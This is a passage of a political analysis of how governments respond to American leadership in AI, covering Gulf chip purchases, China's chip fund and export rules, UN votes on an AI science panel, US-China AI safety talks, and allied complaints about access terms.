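The Gulf states are closer to joining. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a partnership with Microsoft, and in May 2025 the Emirates and Saudi Arabia announced large data-centre projects during a visit by Trump. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. Instead of hedging, the Gulf states gave up a Chinese option and got more American technology. They may still have gained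 some influence, since they have plenty of cheap energy and money to host data centres that American companies will come to rely on.

### China's attempt to close the gap

China is the only state that plainly objects to the American lead itself. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the American export controls, though the controls surely made the effort more urgent. The fund's third phase, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion.

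China has also turned down American technology that it could have had. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government that mainly wanted better terms of access would have taken the chips. Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does, which is why the United States is still trying to cut off their access to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia.

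The best example of soft balancing over AI also comes from China. In October 2025, Beijing announced rules that would have required case-by-case approval for rare-earth exports used to make the most advanced chips, or in AI research with possible military uses. The rules would have frustrated American policy at some cost to Chinese exporters, and they helped bring about a truce. But Beijing was responding to American tariffs and export controls as well as to the AI lead.

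China's military use of AI is the closest thing to hard balancing. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as approaching, and its armed forces have been buying AI for years. But no other great power has joined China in a military alliance to offset American AI, so the coalition that balance-of-power theory predicts has not formed.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal is a bid for legitimacy because it appeals to governments that fear being left out. The organization would count as soft balancing if members used it to adopt rules or technical standards that shut out American systems. If it only offered training and cheap Chinese models, it would be competing with the United States for followers, much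 as Pax Silica competes with China.

### Votes at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. That July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, and each power accepted the other's text.

The American position then changed. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

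The apparent American isolation in the vote came mostly from a change in Washington's own position. The panel can assess evidence but cannot regulate anyone, so supporting it placed no obligations on other governments. More than 70 of the 193 members recorded no position, not even an abstention. At most two of the 35 countries that signed the American declaration four months later can have voted against the panel. Evidently, many governments either see no contradiction in supporting both UN advice on AI and American opposition to strict regulation, or are willing to sign most non-binding documents.

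### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

China has tried to catch up while also holding direct talks with the United States. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has been only partly adopted. Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks in November still used the older one, and a footnote in the San Francisco Declaration explains that for some participants "super intelligence" just means artificial intelligence.

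On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected AI talks with China to lead the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

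Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). China had objected to the new chip rule two days earlier and threatened countermeasures, but chips did not appear in its official account of the meeting. The dispute remained unresolved.

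An alert channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not ease the fear that the leading country will later exploit its lead, because neither government has promised to limit the AI systems it builds or how it uses them. Still, a state that expected to be dominated soon would gain little from exchanging testing methods, so China's willingness to talk fits the view that it still expects to catch up.

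### What governments are objecting to

A government could be resisting the lead itself, the terms on which it gets access to American AI, or American policy in general. If it resented the lead, it would try to slow American development or refuse American technology even on good terms. If it resented the terms, it would ask for more access and for assurances that Washington could not withdraw it. If its real grievance were tariffs or Greenland, its position on AI should change as those disputes ease or worsen.

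Most governments outside China want better terms. At the G7 the Europeans asked for a way around the restrictions, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models. No American ally has tried to hold back American AI companies by denying them chips or equipment, the strongest weapon any ally has.

Tariffs and alliance disputes make it hard to separate the motives behind states' responses to the AI lead. These disputes involve the same president as AI policy, arose in the same two years and often go through the same office. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, helped run the tariff negotiations, and his department also issues export licences for chips and ordered the June cut-off. Gulf governments promised vast investments in the United States in the same month they announced their data centres. A European official who supports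 a domestic cloud industry may be thinking of Mythos, Greenland and car tariffs together, and could not say how much each contributed to that support.

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. It spared eighteen close partners but placed seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, in a more restricted group. The European Commission and the Polish government protested at once. The terms of access are the best explanation for these protests, since Trump had not yet imposed any of his new tariffs and Poland is among the most pro-American countries in Europe. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

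Wilders's reaction in June 2026 supports the same conclusion. He wanted Dutch AI models even though he has long admired Trump, so general hostility to American policy is unlikely to be the reason.

In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. At least six of them were in Pax Silica by June: Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. The threat to an ally's territory had not kept them out. But in November, Britain was the only one of the six to sign the San Francisco Declaration, and no EU member signed it. Distrust of Washington could explain this, as could the EU's practice of making trade policy jointly. Norway's absence suggests distrust slightly more strongly, since Norway is outside the EU.

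The timing of India's entry into Pax Silica suggests that wider policy affects who joins. India was absent from the launch, when it faced a 50 per cent American tariff, and signed in February 2026, less than three weeks after its trade deal with Washington. We cannot tell whether India held back or Washington left it out. India's computing programme was already under way in 2024, before the tariff, so the tariff dispute cannot explain why it began. Nor can tension with Washington explain Canada's original C$2 billion, though it may explain the money Ottawa added after Trump threatened to annex the country.

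These comparisons suggest that restricted access is enough to make friendly governments want an alternative, while tariffs and threats affect how urgently they pursue it and which American projects they join. The evidence about access is stronger, because governments objected to the restrictions even when they had few other complaints about the United States.

Singapore could soon provide a better test of whether the terms of access drive states away from American AI. It faced only the lowest general tariff in 2025, has no territorial dispute with Washington and has joined every stage of Pax Silica, but it now needs licences for the most advanced chips. If it starts to buy Chinese chips or pay for alternatives it had done without, the terms of access will be the most likely reason. Brazil is subject to the same licensing rule but has also faced punitive tariffs over the prosecution of Bolsonaro.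 If Brazil turns away from American AI and Singapore does not, Brazil's wider quarrel with Washington will be the better explanation.
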